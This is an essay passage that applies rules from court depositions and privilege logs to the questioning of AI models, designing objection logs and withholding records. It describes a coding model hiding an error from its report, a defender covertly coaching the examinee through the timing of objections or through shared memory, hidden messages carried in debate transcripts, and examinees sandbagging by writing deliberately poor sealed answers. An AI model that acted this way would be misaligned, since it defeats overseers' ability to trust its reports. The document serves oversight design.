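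Whether a model accepts a falsehood can depend heavily on how the question introduces it. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave an Italian model, Minerva-7B, falsehoods about 25 facts in five different framings. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for between one and four. In 25 cases the model gave the false answer although its internal activations contained the correct one, and suppressing the internal signal for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of them. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that an examinee can have the information it needs to object and still not use it unless asked.

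Telling the examinee to look for false premises before it answers can make it challenge more of them, but it may also challenge many sound questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested such an instruction on Llama-3.1-8B with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones, all from Reddit users. The instruction raised the share of false premises the model explicitly challenged from 0% to 74%, but with it the model also challenged 57% of the sound questions.

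At those rates, an examinee in the running example would raise 592 sound objections and 10,944 meritless ones. The example assumes almost the same catch rate, 75%, but only 400 meritless objections, about 2% of the sound questions. Wagner reduced the meritless objections, though to a rate still well above 2%, by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and giving the instruction only when the probe indicated a bad premise. The model then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, which would mean 336 sound objections and 2,688 meritless ones in the example.

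Larger models can have the same problem. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that catch more false premises usually reject more true ones too. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash identified 93–98% of the false premises but accepted only 13–33% of the true ones. With web search, on simpler questions built from a database of facts, it accepted 76% of the true ones. They attribute the problem to fact-checking that rejects any claim it can't prove. This would do less harm if the ground for objecting were "assumes an unproved fact", which is sound even if the fact later turns out to be true. But a defender that objected to every premise missing from the record would still object to many harmless questions.

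Models also differ widely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices on 110 questions with false premises, and the model made up answers to 69% of them. Comparable Gemma, Llama and Ministral models did so for about 26%, 13% and 7%. A waiver rule that is fair to the Ministral model would be harsh on the on-device one.

Leading questions look less dangerous, at least when they are mild and the examinee can check the answer. *SemVerBench* (2026) gave models 61 hard questions about software version rules, some with a hint such as "I think the answer is...". False hints typically changed the answers to two questions at most. But correct hints raised Claude Sonnet's score from 67% to 97%, so even a correct hint can spoil evidence, because the transcript no longer shows what the examinee would have answered by itself. Leading questions may also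 draw out less detail. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that its simulated deposition witness answered leading questions much more briefly than open ones, though this behaviour was partly built into the simulator.

Today's strongest models may notice more than the ones in these experiments, so a team should measure its own examinee before it treats silence as waiver. It could insert questions it knows are faulty into some sessions and count how many the examinee flags. In the running example, 4% of all questions are faulty but only about 1% of the unflagged ones are (200 of 19,000), so silence is fairly good evidence that a question was sound. If the examinee flagged nothing, as Llama did without the instruction, silence would be no evidence. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, though, so the test could overstate how many real faults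 the examinee would flag.

Strict waiver also puts the loss on the wrong party. In a lawsuit, the side that stayed silent bears the loss. When a team questions a model to find out what it did, the team ends up with the misleading answer. It therefore makes sense for waiver to stop the defender from demanding late that an answer be excluded, but not to stop the judge or the team from correcting a flaw they find themselves.

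An examinee may also correct a false premise while answering, without formally objecting. It seems fair to count that as an objection made in time. The software should still flag it, because readers easily miss such corrections. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated how accurate a statement was before and after reading a model's response to it, and most forms of pushback didn't reliably convey that the statement was false.

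## Objections that tell the witness what to say

A lawyer who doesn't immediately object to the form of a question loses the objection, so at most depositions the witness hears the objection before answering. That gives the lawyer a chance to coach the witness. An objection that argues the point or suggests an answer is called a speaking objection, and it can be as short as three words.

*Security National Bank of Sioux City v. Abbott Laboratories* (Bennett, 2014) reproduces many examples from the depositions of two employees of Abbott, which makes baby formula. The opposing lawyer asked one of them why Abbott pasteurises its formula before a heat treatment that is hot enough to kill bacteria. Her own lawyer said "If you know", and added that she wasn't a production person and didn't need to guess. She answered, "I don't know." At another point the opposing lawyer asked whether he could get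 on the outside of an industrial dryer. Her lawyer objected that the question was "vague and ambiguous", because everything that isn't inside the dryer is outside it, and she replied, "Rephrase the question."

A lawyer who interjects "if you know" prompts the witness to say she doesn't know, which ends the line of questioning and is hard to disprove. The phrase sounds harmless because a witness shouldn't guess anyway. Objecting that a question is "vague" gives her a reason to put off answering. Sometimes the lawyer prompted the witness more openly. When she said she didn't know where a test had taken place, the lawyer told her, "Yes, you do. Read it", and she then answered from the document.

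Lawyers can also coach a witness while objecting on an ordinary ground. Schwab (2021), in *Clarity Sports International LLC v. Redland Sports*, describes a lawyer who objected that a question was argumentative and then added, "I'm sure there's more possibilities than just that." The witness replied, "Yeah, I was going to say that's one of the possibilities." Schwab ordered the two lawyers on that side to pay 20% of their opponents' costs for the deposition. The opponents had estimated that the two lawyers talked for a third of the deposition, but some of the lawyers' objections were valid.

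### The ban on suggestive objections

The requirement to keep objections short began as an addition to a ban on private conversations between witnesses and their lawyers. In the deposition that led to *Hall v. Clifton Precision* (Gawthrop, 1993), the witness's lawyer told him at the start that they could stop and talk whenever he wanted. The lawyer then interrupted twice, first because the witness supposedly wanted to ask him what "document" meant, and later to go over an exhibit with the witness before he answered a question about it. The court prohibited private conferences for the whole deposition, including coffee breaks and overnight recesses, unless they were about whether to claim a privilege. A witness who didn't understand a question had to ask the questioning lawyer to explain it.

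Gawthrop saw that lawyers could get around this ban by putting the same advice into a long objection, so he ordered them to state the basis of an objection "and nothing more". An amendment to the Federal Rules, then awaiting approval, contained a similar limit. Rule 30(c)(2) now requires lawyers to state objections concisely and "in a nonargumentative and nonsuggestive manner". The phrase "if you know" is concise and nonargumentative, but it still violates the rule because it is suggestive.

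### Security National Bank v. Abbott

The bank, acting for a child identified as J.M.K., claimed that bacteria in Abbott's formula had caused the child permanent brain damage. A jury found for Abbott in January 2014. Before the trial, Bennett had to rule on objections in the deposition transcripts that the two sides wanted to use. He noticed how many of the objections came from one of Abbott's lawyers, though the bank's lawyer had never complained.

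In the depositions of Bridget Barrett-Reis and Sharon Bottock, Abbott's lawyer objected to the "form" of a question at least 115 times, on about half the pages of testimony. At least 65 of these objections were in Bottock's deposition, and Bottock responded to most of them with "Rephrase". Once she said "So rephrase", which Bennett took as a sign that she was acting on the objection. The lawyer's name appears 381 times in the Bottock transcript, nearly three times a page.

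The lawyer said she had been steering the questioner away from factual mistakes and speeding things up. Bennett thought neither was her job, and that the constant commentary could hardly have saved time. He punished the coaching and the interruptions, but not the "form" objections themselves, because some courts accept or even require them. The lawyer had told him she was trained to object this way, so he chose a penalty meant to change the training. She or a partner had to make a video explaining his ruling and how to comply with it, and send it to almost every litigator in the firm worldwide.

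An appeals court reversed the penalty in August 2015. Judge Murphy (2015; not the Murphy who wrote *Tools for Truth*) gave two reasons in *Security National Bank of Sioux City v. Jones Day*. Bennett hadn't warned the lawyer that he was considering such an unusual penalty, so she had no chance to argue against it. The penalty also came about two years after the depositions, too late to deter misconduct in the case. One of the three judges didn't join the part about delay.

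The appeal court assumed without deciding that the lawyer had done something punishable, so it neither endorsed nor rejected Bennett's account of the coaching. Its opinion includes some facts in the lawyer's favour. The questioner had finished both depositions well within the seven hours allowed. When the lawyer pointed Bennett to parts of the Bottock transcript during the trial, Bennett said he "didn't see anything remotely improper" in them.

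Bennett admitted that nobody could know for certain what the witnesses would have said without the objections, but he found it inconceivable that they would have asked for clarification so regularly. He compared the case to *Phillips v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust* (1994), where a lawyer interrupted at least 49 times in an hour and a half. After 21 of the objections, the witness asked for clarification or said he didn't understand. The court noted that he did this almost exclusively after his lawyer had objected or interrupted. The same pattern would appear if the lawyer had objected to exactly the confusing questions, but the court thought the questions were apparently clear. It called the lawyer's conduct "obnoxious" but imposed no penalty, partly because the rule was new and partly because the questioner had been able to finish.

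Coaching still leads to new rulings. In *Guggenheim Securities, LLC v. Falcon's Beyond Global, LLC* (2025), a New York court found that a lawyer had coached witnesses and made speaking objections in five depositions. *Court Sanctions Attorney For "Conduct Intended To Harass"* (Eilender, Wurtzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court had already told the lawyer by telephone to stop. The court made the lawyer's side pay legal fees but refused to order more questioning, because the other side had completed the depositions and couldn't adequately identify any missing answers.

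In *Cartagena v. Dixon*, Willis (2026) ordered a second deposition, limited to two hours and a few topics. When the questioner asked whether the witness knew that a company had produced a video, his lawyer objected, "How could he know what off the books produces?" The witness said "I don't recall" at least 46 times during the deposition, including when asked for the name of his own Instagram account. His lawyer kept telling him not to answer, after a judge had ruled that he must. The witness may have been evasive without any help, so the 46 answers are weak evidence that the speaking objections affected what he said. Willis refused to appoint a special master to preside over the second deposition, because courts rarely do so.

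### How much an objection should say

The questioner needs to know the ground of an objection in order to fix the question, and a judge needs to know it in order to rule. But the witness hears it too, and may learn from it how to answer. American courts disagree about whether informing the questioner and the judge matters more than avoiding coaching the witness.

Some courts restrict lawyers to a few set phrases. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Rule CV-30. Depositions Upon Oral Examination* limits them to "Objection, leading" or "Objection, form" about a question and "Objection, nonresponsive" about an answer, unless the parties agree otherwise. Willis cites an earlier New York ruling for the point that courts have told lawyers to use the single word "objection" or at most a short phrase.

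Bennett thinks lawyers must state a ground, because "form" names a whole category of faults, just as "improper" does. The questioner has to ask what is wrong, which takes longer than if the lawyer had said "compound" at first. A judge who reads the transcript later "must be clairvoyant or must guess". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee refused a request to limit one lawyer to the word "objection", because that appeared to conflict with the lawyer's duty to specify the basis. Under the Middle District of Florida's compromise, the lawyer gives the ground only if the questioner asks, so the judge still has to guess when the questioner doesn't ask.

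Bare objections are meant to prevent coaching, but Bottock's deposition suggests they don't do so reliably. Many of the objections she answered with "Rephrase" stated no ground, and she only had to notice that her lawyer disliked the question.

Naming some grounds also coaches the witness more than naming others. Under *Cincinnati Insurance v. Serrano*, a 2012 Kansas ruling that Bennett quotes, lawyers may say "compound" or "leading" but must say "form" instead of "vague" unless the questioner asks for more. This seems sensible, because a witness who hears "compound" may answer the two halves of the question separately, which helps the questioner, while one who hears "vague" may claim not to understand.

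The law firm Sidley calls the result a conundrum for lawyers, because Bennett's ruling appears to criticise counsel both for saying too little and for saying too much. Niehoff and Hickey argue in *Unspeakable Objections* (2025) that the line between a proper "working" objection and a speaking objection is less clear than some lawyers believe and some judges have suggested.

Dalzell's (2004) ruling in *Birdine v. City of Coatesville* shows how fine the distinction can be. Dalzell thought that Hall went too far in forbidding most objections, but agreed that they should be brief. A questioner had asked a police officer how close one person came to another, and the officer's lawyer objected that the officer had already testified to "within five feet". Dalzell ruled that this suggested the answer, and that the lawyer should have said that the witness had already answered the question that day.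 That version leaves out the distance, but it still reminds the officer to repeat his earlier answer.

### When the witness is a model

Courts face this choice because everyone at a deposition, including the witness, hears the same words. Software can show the questioner and the judge a full explanation and show the examinee nothing. So for AI systems, what an objection should say depends mainly on who will read it.

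The examinee reads anything the defender writes into its context. Suppose the questioner asks the coding model, "When did you decide to hide the error?" and the defender objects, "Assumes an unproved fact, since the examinee may have taken the error for a harmless warning." The examinee now has an innocent explanation to adopt, whether or not it is true. Like a faulty question, the explanation stays in the context and can affect later answers.

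A fixed list of codes limits what the defender can send. The list could have one code for each of the seven faults that a questioner can fix immediately, such as "leading" or "compound". Counting silence, the defender would have eight options per turn. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so eight options carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per turn. Over 40 questions that is 120 bits, enough for 15 characters of text at 8 bits each. A free-text objection of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to 332 bits in a single turn, although most of those combinations would be gibberish.

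To use all 120 bits, the defender would have to object to seven questions in eight, which anyone would notice. In the running example it objects to 5% of turns, or two per session on average. At that rate the codes can carry about 0.43 bits a turn, or 17 bits a session:

- Whether the defender objects at a given turn carries up to 0.29 bits, or 11.5 bits a session.
- Which code it uses carries up to log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits, but only on the 5% of turns with an objection. That adds 0.14 bits a turn, or 5.6 bits a session.

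So about two-thirds of the capacity comes from the choice of when to object. Replacing the seven codes with just the word "objection", as some courts do, would remove only the other third, and the judge would no longer know the grounds for each objection.

These are upper limits on how much information a defender could send, and they don't measure harm. To use the whole capacity, the defender and the examinee would need a shared code, which two copies of one model might conceivably work out without agreeing on it beforehand. Simple coaching needs no such code, because a single bit is enough to tell the examinee to be careful with a question.

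| What the examinee sees | Upper limit per turn | What the questioner and judge see | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A free-text objection of 20 tokens | 332 bits | The ground and an explanation | The defender can supply the answer |
| One of seven codes, or silence | 3 bits | The ground | The code can show the examinee what to dispute |
| "Objection", or silence | 1 bit | No ground | It still marks the question as risky |
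| Nothing | 0 bits directly | The ground and an explanation | The examinee gets no warning, and a reworded question can reveal the objection |

Hiding the objection works best if the defender sees each question before the examinee does. The questioner can then reword a faulty question, and the examinee sees only the final version. If the examinee has already seen "When did you decide to hide the error?" and the questioner then asks "Did you leave the error out?", the examinee can infer that somebody objected and to which word. The defender can still influence what the examinee reads by objecting until the questioner asks something harmless. The team could allow one rewording per question and keep the original in the log.

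Hiding objections also deprives an honest examinee of a useful warning. The team could instead tell the examinee at the start of every session that some questions may contain false assumptions, and that it should correct them. Because the examinee gets the same instruction every time, it learns nothing about any particular question. Gawthrop similarly ordered questioners to tell witnesses at the start to ask the questioner for any clarification. But warning a model about false assumptions can also make it challenge many sound questions, as Wagner found.

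The software should also record everything else that reaches the examinee. Daily Journal's *Remote deposition coaching texts trigger rare tentative terminating sanctions* (2026) describes a wrongful-dismissal case in California in which a defence lawyer texted witnesses during remote depositions. The other side noticed what looked like a phone reflected in a witness's glasses, and the defence later handed over more than 70 messages. The judge tentatively imposed a penalty that would effectively have established the employer's liability, but the case settled before she made it final. Speaking objections appear in the transcript, but a defender that can write to a file or shared memory that the examinee reads could coach it without leaving anything in the objection log.

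### Messages in sound objections

A defender can coach the witness by choosing which objections to make, even if all of them are sound. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a similar problem in debate. In one example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants to suggest that the damage came from neglected maintenance. It can choose evidence that supports the first claim and hints at the second. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also picks up a message that wasn't part of the debate.

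Their theorems are about the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. One debater works through a long computation and reports the probability that each step's result is 1. The opponent makes its own estimate and can stop the debate if the report looks wrong, and the verifier then checks that step. The estimates come from samples and are never exact, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. A debater can exploit this by adding a small amount Δ to every report if a hidden bit is +1 and subtracting it if the bit is −1.

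If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is at least 150 and is larger for computations more sensitive to errors, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. The information the transcript reveals about the hidden bit grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it levels off. Stopping the debate also reveals information, because the verifier sees the disputed report and the samples used to check it.

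Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a series of reports together. The verifier averages the errors over the last W steps, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Honest errors mostly cancel, but a constant shift in one direction doesn't. An honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater that shifts its reports by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most once in 150 debates. A longer series exposes smaller shifts but gives the verifier more to check.

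A team could look for patterns in a defender's objections in the same way. Suppose half of the 800 faulty questions in the running example are about concealment, and the defender flags 90% of those but only 60% of the others. The defender still makes 600 sound objections, as before, and a judge who reviewed them one at a time would uphold them all. But an examinee that could see the objections might learn to be careful about concealment. To detect the pattern, the team has to know which faulty questions the defender didn't flag, and it can find out by planting some faulty questions itself.

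The theorems don't show that models would do any of this. They cover one way of shifting probabilities, which sends information to the verifier, whereas a coaching defender sends it to the witness. A defender that can write free text also needs only one objection. In the theorems, with d at its minimum of 150, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T doesn't reach 1 until the debate has run for about 5.8 million steps.

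### Testing whether an objection changes the answer

Bennett couldn't find out what Bottock would have said if her lawyer had kept quiet, but a team questioning a model can test this by running the same moment twice, once with the objection and once without it.

1. Save the examinee's state after the question and before the answer.
2. Restore it twice, and put the objection into the context of one copy only.
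3. Let both copies answer, with the same settings.
4. Have a grader who doesn't know which copy saw the objection sort the answers into direct answers, corrections of the premise, requests to rephrase, and "I don't know".
5. Repeat this many times, with many different questions.

A third copy of the examinee should see a neutral remark about as long as the objection, such as "The defender has noted this question for the record." If that remark changes the answers as much as the objection does, the examinee is reacting to the interruption rather than to the ground for the objection.

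The team should test sound questions and faulty ones separately. If the defender objects to a sound question and the examinee starts saying "I don't know", the objection has done harm. If the defender objects to a question with a false premise and the examinee starts correcting the premise, the objection has helped, provided the correction is true. The team can check the correction in scenarios it built itself, because it knows what happened in them.

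Detecting a large effect doesn't take many answers. If "I don't know" rises from 10% of answers to 30%, about 60 answers in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 per group. The answers should come from different questions, since 60 answers to one question show only how the examinee handles that question.

The team could also run this test routinely. In the running example, a copy of the examinee would answer each of the 1,000 flagged turns once more, with the objection hidden if the examinee originally saw it and shown if it didn't. This would add only 5% to the 20,000 answers. Although the team can't tell from one pair of answers whether a particular objection changed the answer, it can estimate from all 1,000 pairs how often objections change answers, if it also measures how often two copies answer differently when they see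 the same text.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for objections, and the related evidence is indirect. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) put 1,000 trivia questions to Qwen3-8B. For each question, they had the model judge ten candidate answers separately, then added up its confidence in them, adjusting for overlapping answers. Since competing answers can't all be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1, but it often did, and it tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that the model's confidence in a claim rises because the claim is in the prompt, especially if the model knows little about the subject.

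If they are right, a defender who slips a fact into an objection will have the most influence where the examinee knows least. But the experiment measured confidence in candidate answers, none of which came from a third party with an interest in the outcome. An examinee might instead mostly ignore a defender's false suggestions and adopt the true ones, as Claude Sonnet did with the questioner's hints in SemVerBench.

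## What the objection log records and how withheld answers are listed

The objection log has to contain enough information for a judge who wasn't present to rule on an objection without reading the whole session. The format below adapts legal records to AI questioning, and nobody appears to have tested it.

### The fields of an entry

Each flagged turn gets an entry that gives the session and turn number, so the judge can find it in the transcript, and then the exact question. A summary such as "asked when the examinee omitted the error" would be useless, because it leaves out "hide", the word that prompted the objection.

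The ground code comes from a fixed list, which limits coaching and stops the objecting side from inventing grounds. In one of the Abbott depositions, the company's lawyer objected that a question was a "non sequitur", and Bennett pointed out that this isn't a proper objection.

The judge also needs to know who objected, because an examinee may know a premise is false, while a defender usually knows only that it is unproved. The entry should record whether the objection came before or after the answer, and whether the examinee saw the objection, so that the judge can account for possible coaching or sandbagging.

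If the questioner rewords the question, the entry keeps both versions and shows which one the examinee answered. If the questioner lets the question stand, it can write a short defense of the question, but it should do so before seeing the answer, or it could make up a justification to fit. The entry records the answer word for word, since the examinee may have used it to correct a false premise in the question. The last field, the ruling, stays blank until the judge reaches the entry.

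Here is a complete entry for the question about the coding model's report:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Turn | Session 212, turn 10 |
| Exact question | "When did you decide to hide the error?" |
| Ground code | Assumes an unproved fact |
| Who objected | Defender |
| Timing | Before the answer; the examinee didn't see the objection |
| Rephrased question | None |
| Questioner's reply | "The test output at turn 7 contains the error, and the final report leaves it out." |
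| Answer | "I dropped the error from the report after the second test run. I took it for a harmless warning." |
| Ruling | Objection sound. Turn 7 proves that the examinee left the error out, but not that it meant to hide it. The answer may be used to show when, but not to show concealment. |

The questioner's reply saves the judge the most work. Because it cites turn 7, the judge can check that turn instead of searching all nine earlier turns for proof of the fact. If the questioner can't cite anything, the judge can uphold the objection without a search, though a careless questioner may overlook proof that exists.

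Other grounds need less context. A judge can usually tell from the question alone whether it is compound or argumentative, but a question that seems ambiguous may be clear to someone who has read the previous two turns. It seems better for the software to attach those turns only for the grounds that need them. Ohio's judges watched a minute or two of tape before every objection, but if the software attached two turns to every entry, the judge's 200 readings would cover only 66 entries.

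Software can copy the turn number, question, timing and answer from the session. Only the ground for the objection, the questioner's reply and the ruling require judgement. The team should store the log where neither side can alter it.

### The Redfern schedule

International arbitration uses a similar form. Companies and governments bring disputes to a private tribunal instead of a court, and each side can ask the other for documents. According to *Production of Documents*, from the World Bank's centre for investment disputes (ICSID), tribunals often organise these requests in a table called a Redfern schedule. Its four columns list the documents requested, the reasons for the request, the other side's objections, and the tribunal's decision. The schedule for a mining dispute with Indonesia, attached to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 5*, has seven columns, including one for the requesting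 side's reply to the objections.

With this layout, the tribunal can read the whole argument over a request in one row. The main difference from the objection log is that the requesting side has to justify every request in advance. If the log had the same rule, the questioner in the running example would have to justify 20,000 questions, although 19,000 of them draw no objection. It makes more sense to ask for a justification only after an objection.

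Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Armesto Schedule* (2020) describes a vertical version of the schedule, with each request on its own page. The sample entry is also vertical because long answers are hard to read in narrow columns.

A good form doesn't keep the number of requests down. Swiss Arbitration's *Taming the Beast* (2025) reports that many users of arbitration think parties make too many broad requests and tribunals grant them too readily. Those users have found document production burdensome and not necessarily helpful in reaching better decisions. An objection log could have the same problem, because it makes each objection easier to rule on but gives nobody a reason to object less.

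### Privilege logs

An entry for a withheld answer is harder to write, because the judge has to decide whether withholding the answer was justified without seeing it. American lawyers have the same problem with privileged documents. Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party that withholds such a document to describe it in a way that "will enable other parties to assess the claim", without revealing the privileged content. The list of these descriptions is called a privilege log, and a typical entry gives the date, the author, the recipients and a brief description of the subject.

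The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) dates the privilege log requirement to 1993, before parties routinely had millions of pages of electronic documents. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *It Has Been a Privilege* that the rules don't require a separate entry for each document, though courts and opponents usually expect one. Berman (2026), in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*, counts at least five kinds of log. Some list only metadata, such as dates and email addresses, and others describe documents by category.

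In 2021 the committee responsible for the federal civil rules reported that plaintiffs and defendants disagreed about virtually every aspect of privilege logs, including their format, detail, cost and timing. The US Supreme Court (2025) then adopted amendments to Rules 16 and 26, which took effect on 1 December 2025. Both sides must now tell the court early in the case how and when they propose to list what they withhold, and the judge can include the method in the scheduling order.

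The amendments don't force the two sides to agree. In its note, which Berman reproduces, the committee says that no single format would suit every case and that the judge can impose a method without the parties' consent. The committee warns that delivering a log near the end of the evidence-gathering period can cause serious problems, and recommends handing it over in instalments so that a judge can settle disputes early and the parties can apply the rulings to the remaining documents.

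A team questioning a model could do the same by finalizing its list of reasons for withholding answers before the first session. The judge could then rule on a few withheld answers from the first 20 sessions, and the team could correct the instructions before running the other 480.

If the description isn't enough to settle a dispute, a judge can read the withheld document privately, which lawyers call in camera review. The other side sees the document only if the judge rejects the claim for withholding it. This protects the secret but takes the judge's time, and the side arguing for disclosure has to argue about a document it hasn't read.

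### What courts found when they checked

The best-known recent case is Epic v. Apple, in which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, accused Apple of disobeying an order to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple withheld many internal documents as privileged, then withdrew many of those claims after a second review. The court had special masters (people appointed to help the judge) examine disputed documents, and both sides could object to their decisions. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on these objections by entry number. For entry 2605, it let Apple black out a single message that passed on one person's opinion.

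According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Epic v. Apple*, the trial court found that Apple had significantly over-withheld ordinary business documents and that its errors only "flow[ed] in one direction". Both findings were central to the court's decision to hold Apple in contempt. Smith's (2025) appeals court opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, issued in December 2025, reversed part of the contempt sanctions but found the rejection of Apple's privilege claims reasonable.

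Errors that all go in one direction are suspicious, because careless mistakes should go both ways, but they don't prove bad faith. A party generally loses privilege over a document by handing it over, but can still hand over a withheld document later, so a cautious lawyer will also err towards withholding. A model trained never to leak personal data would probably do the same. Checking which answers the examinee wrongly withheld would be more informative. If most of them would have made it look bad, caution is a poor explanation.

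Two sets of cases against Amazon provide numbers. In the first, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling customers in its Prime subscription without their informed consent. The FTC questioned some of Amazon's privilege claims in early 2024, and Amazon's lawyers replied that their review had been thorough. *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) records that about a year later Amazon withdrew its claims for 91% of the log and produced 69,909 documents. The last of them arrived after the deadline for gathering evidence, and by then the FTC had relied on the log when questioning key witnesses.

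In one withheld email, an Amazon executive shared a news article about the FTC's questions and told staff to be "diligent" about marking documents. Amazon's log described the email as "[d]iscussing or relating to legal advice regarding Amazon's company policies", but the court found no legal advice in it. In another email chain, an employee had added a company lawyer just to make the conversation look privileged. An Amazon lawyer had certified the company's earlier logs under penalty of perjury. The court called the withholding "tantamount to bad faith", but it had already given the FTC 90 more days to gather evidence, and it added only a reprimand.

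A few months earlier, the same judge had privately inspected documents in several antitrust suits against Amazon. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Frame-Wilson v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025) describes the inspection and its outcome. The judge first ordered Amazon to re-check every document it was withholding, then let the plaintiffs choose 100 from the final log. Amazon dropped its claims over 15. Of the remaining 85, the judge ordered Amazon to release 35 in full and 19 in part. That left only 31 of the 100 that Amazon could withhold entirely. One rejected claim covered a business memo with "Privileged & Confidential" in the footer. A lawyer had mainly corrected the memo's style and grammar.

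Amazon also tried to change its grounds. In its log, it claimed protection for five of the 100 documents as lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit, but once the judge was inspecting the documents, it claimed the same protection for dozens more. The judge ruled that Amazon had waived the new claims. An objection log should likewise keep the objecting side's original ground and the date of any later addition. Otherwise, that side could switch to whichever ground seems likely to win.

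These figures don't show how often privilege claims are wrong in general. The courts looked at these logs because the other side was suspicious, and the plaintiffs in the antitrust suits presumably chose the documents they most doubted. A random sample would give a fairer estimate. But Amazon's conduct in the FTC case shows that a large company can produce a detailed log, defend it in writing, and later withdraw nine-tenths of it.

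Most logs never get this much attention. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple*, the plaintiffs challenged tens of thousands of entries in general terms. The court said it didn't have the resources to resolve the dispute, but it ordered Apple to add partly blacked-out documents to the log.

### Refusing a whole line of questions

A lawyer can also claim privilege too broadly at a deposition. In Tallaksen v. Smith, a man accused a California Highway Patrol officer of using excessive force. The officer's lawyer told him not to say whether he had reviewed certain documents, stating "I'm invoking the attorney-client privilege for this entire line of questioning." Presnell on Privileges, a legal blog, reproduces another exchange in which the lawyer refused to let the officer explain what he had meant by "immediate" in a written answer.

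The US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Compel* (2026) required the officer to attend a second deposition, limited to the questions he hadn't answered and reasonable follow-ups. On 12 May 2026, in its *Order re Expenses Under Fed. R. Civ. P. 37(a)(5)(A)* (2026), the court ruled that the refusals weren't substantially justified. It explained that the privilege protects what a lawyer and client say to each other, but not the underlying facts. By refusing the whole topic, the lawyer had also blocked questions unrelated to confidential conversations. The state Attorney General's Office, which had advised him on the objections, had to pay the cost of the other side's motion. According to Presnell on Privileges, the plaintiff put that cost at over $29,000.

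The court was more lenient about the officer's disciplinary memos. His lawyers had answered a request for disciplinary records by saying he had none, on the theory that the memos were only "remedial". The plaintiff's lawyer learned of the memos only when the officer mentioned them under oath. The court ordered their release but thought the theory reasonable enough that it didn't make the officer's side pay the costs. It said his lawyers should nevertheless have disclosed that the memos existed and explained why they thought the request didn't cover them.

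### When a model withholds an answer

The reasoning in Tallaksen implies that an examinee withholding personal data or dangerous instructions should leave out only the harmful detail and answer the rest of the question. It should also give a separate reason each time it withholds something. Otherwise, it could use a refusal to discuss "customer data" at turn 12 to excuse everything it withholds up to turn 40.

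| Question | Useless entry | Good entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Which customers' records did you open?" | "Withheld: privacy" | "Withheld: the names and email addresses of 14 customers, read from the billing database at turn 12. Answered: I opened 14 records and changed none. Names in sealed file." |
| "How would you complete this synthesis?" | "Withheld: hazardous" | "Withheld: about 150 words of laboratory instructions. Answered: I believe I could complete it. Instructions in sealed file, for a cleared judge only." |

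The good entry about customers includes facts that someone could disprove without seeing any names. If the database's logs show that the examinee opened 300 records, or changed one, the entry is false. Nobody can disprove "Withheld: privacy" without opening the sealed file. Asking whether someone could disprove an entry without opening that file seems a workable test of whether the entry lets others "assess the claim", as Rule 26 requires.

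The entry about the synthesis is weaker because nobody can check the examinee's belief that it could complete the work except by reading the instructions. More detail would help the judge but could be dangerous, for example if it revealed which step the examinee had found a way around. Reviewing hazardous answers will therefore depend more on private inspection than reviewing personal data will.

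A short reason code such as "privacy" or "hazardous" is still useful because software can instantly confirm that every withheld answer has a valid code, count how often the examinee uses each one, and flag sessions where it uses one unusually often. But this checks only that the examinee gave an acceptable kind of reason. An examinee avoiding a question can pick "privacy" as easily as one protecting somebody's address. Amazon's entry about "company policies" was longer than a code, but it would have passed the same kind of check because it named a proper ground and described a plausible document.

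The software should therefore write as much of the entry as it can. It can list the files the examinee opened before the question and measure the length of the sealed answer. The examinee doesn't have to write its own log, as a company that withholds documents usually does. A model can also write longer descriptions easily. But the judge's time is still limited. If the examinee withheld 100 answers, opening all of them would use half of the judge's 200 readings.

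Private inspection also works only if the withheld answer exists. A company's emails exist before it decides to withhold them, but a model that declines to answer may never write the answer. The team can require the examinee to write it to the sealed file first, or restart from the saved state and ask again. Neither method guarantees that the judge sees what the examinee would have said openly. An examinee hiding its abilities could put a deliberately poor answer in the file, and a judge would need expertise to notice.

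Partial answers are the hardest to catch. If the examinee names 12 of the 14 customers and says nothing about the other two, the turn looks complete and the log has no entry for it. A rule like the one in Affinity, which made Apple list its partly blacked-out documents, works only if the examinee admits it left something out. The team can test for this in scenarios it builds itself by placing a known number of customer records in the database and comparing the examinee's answers and log entries with that number.

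## Choosing which recorded turns the judge reads

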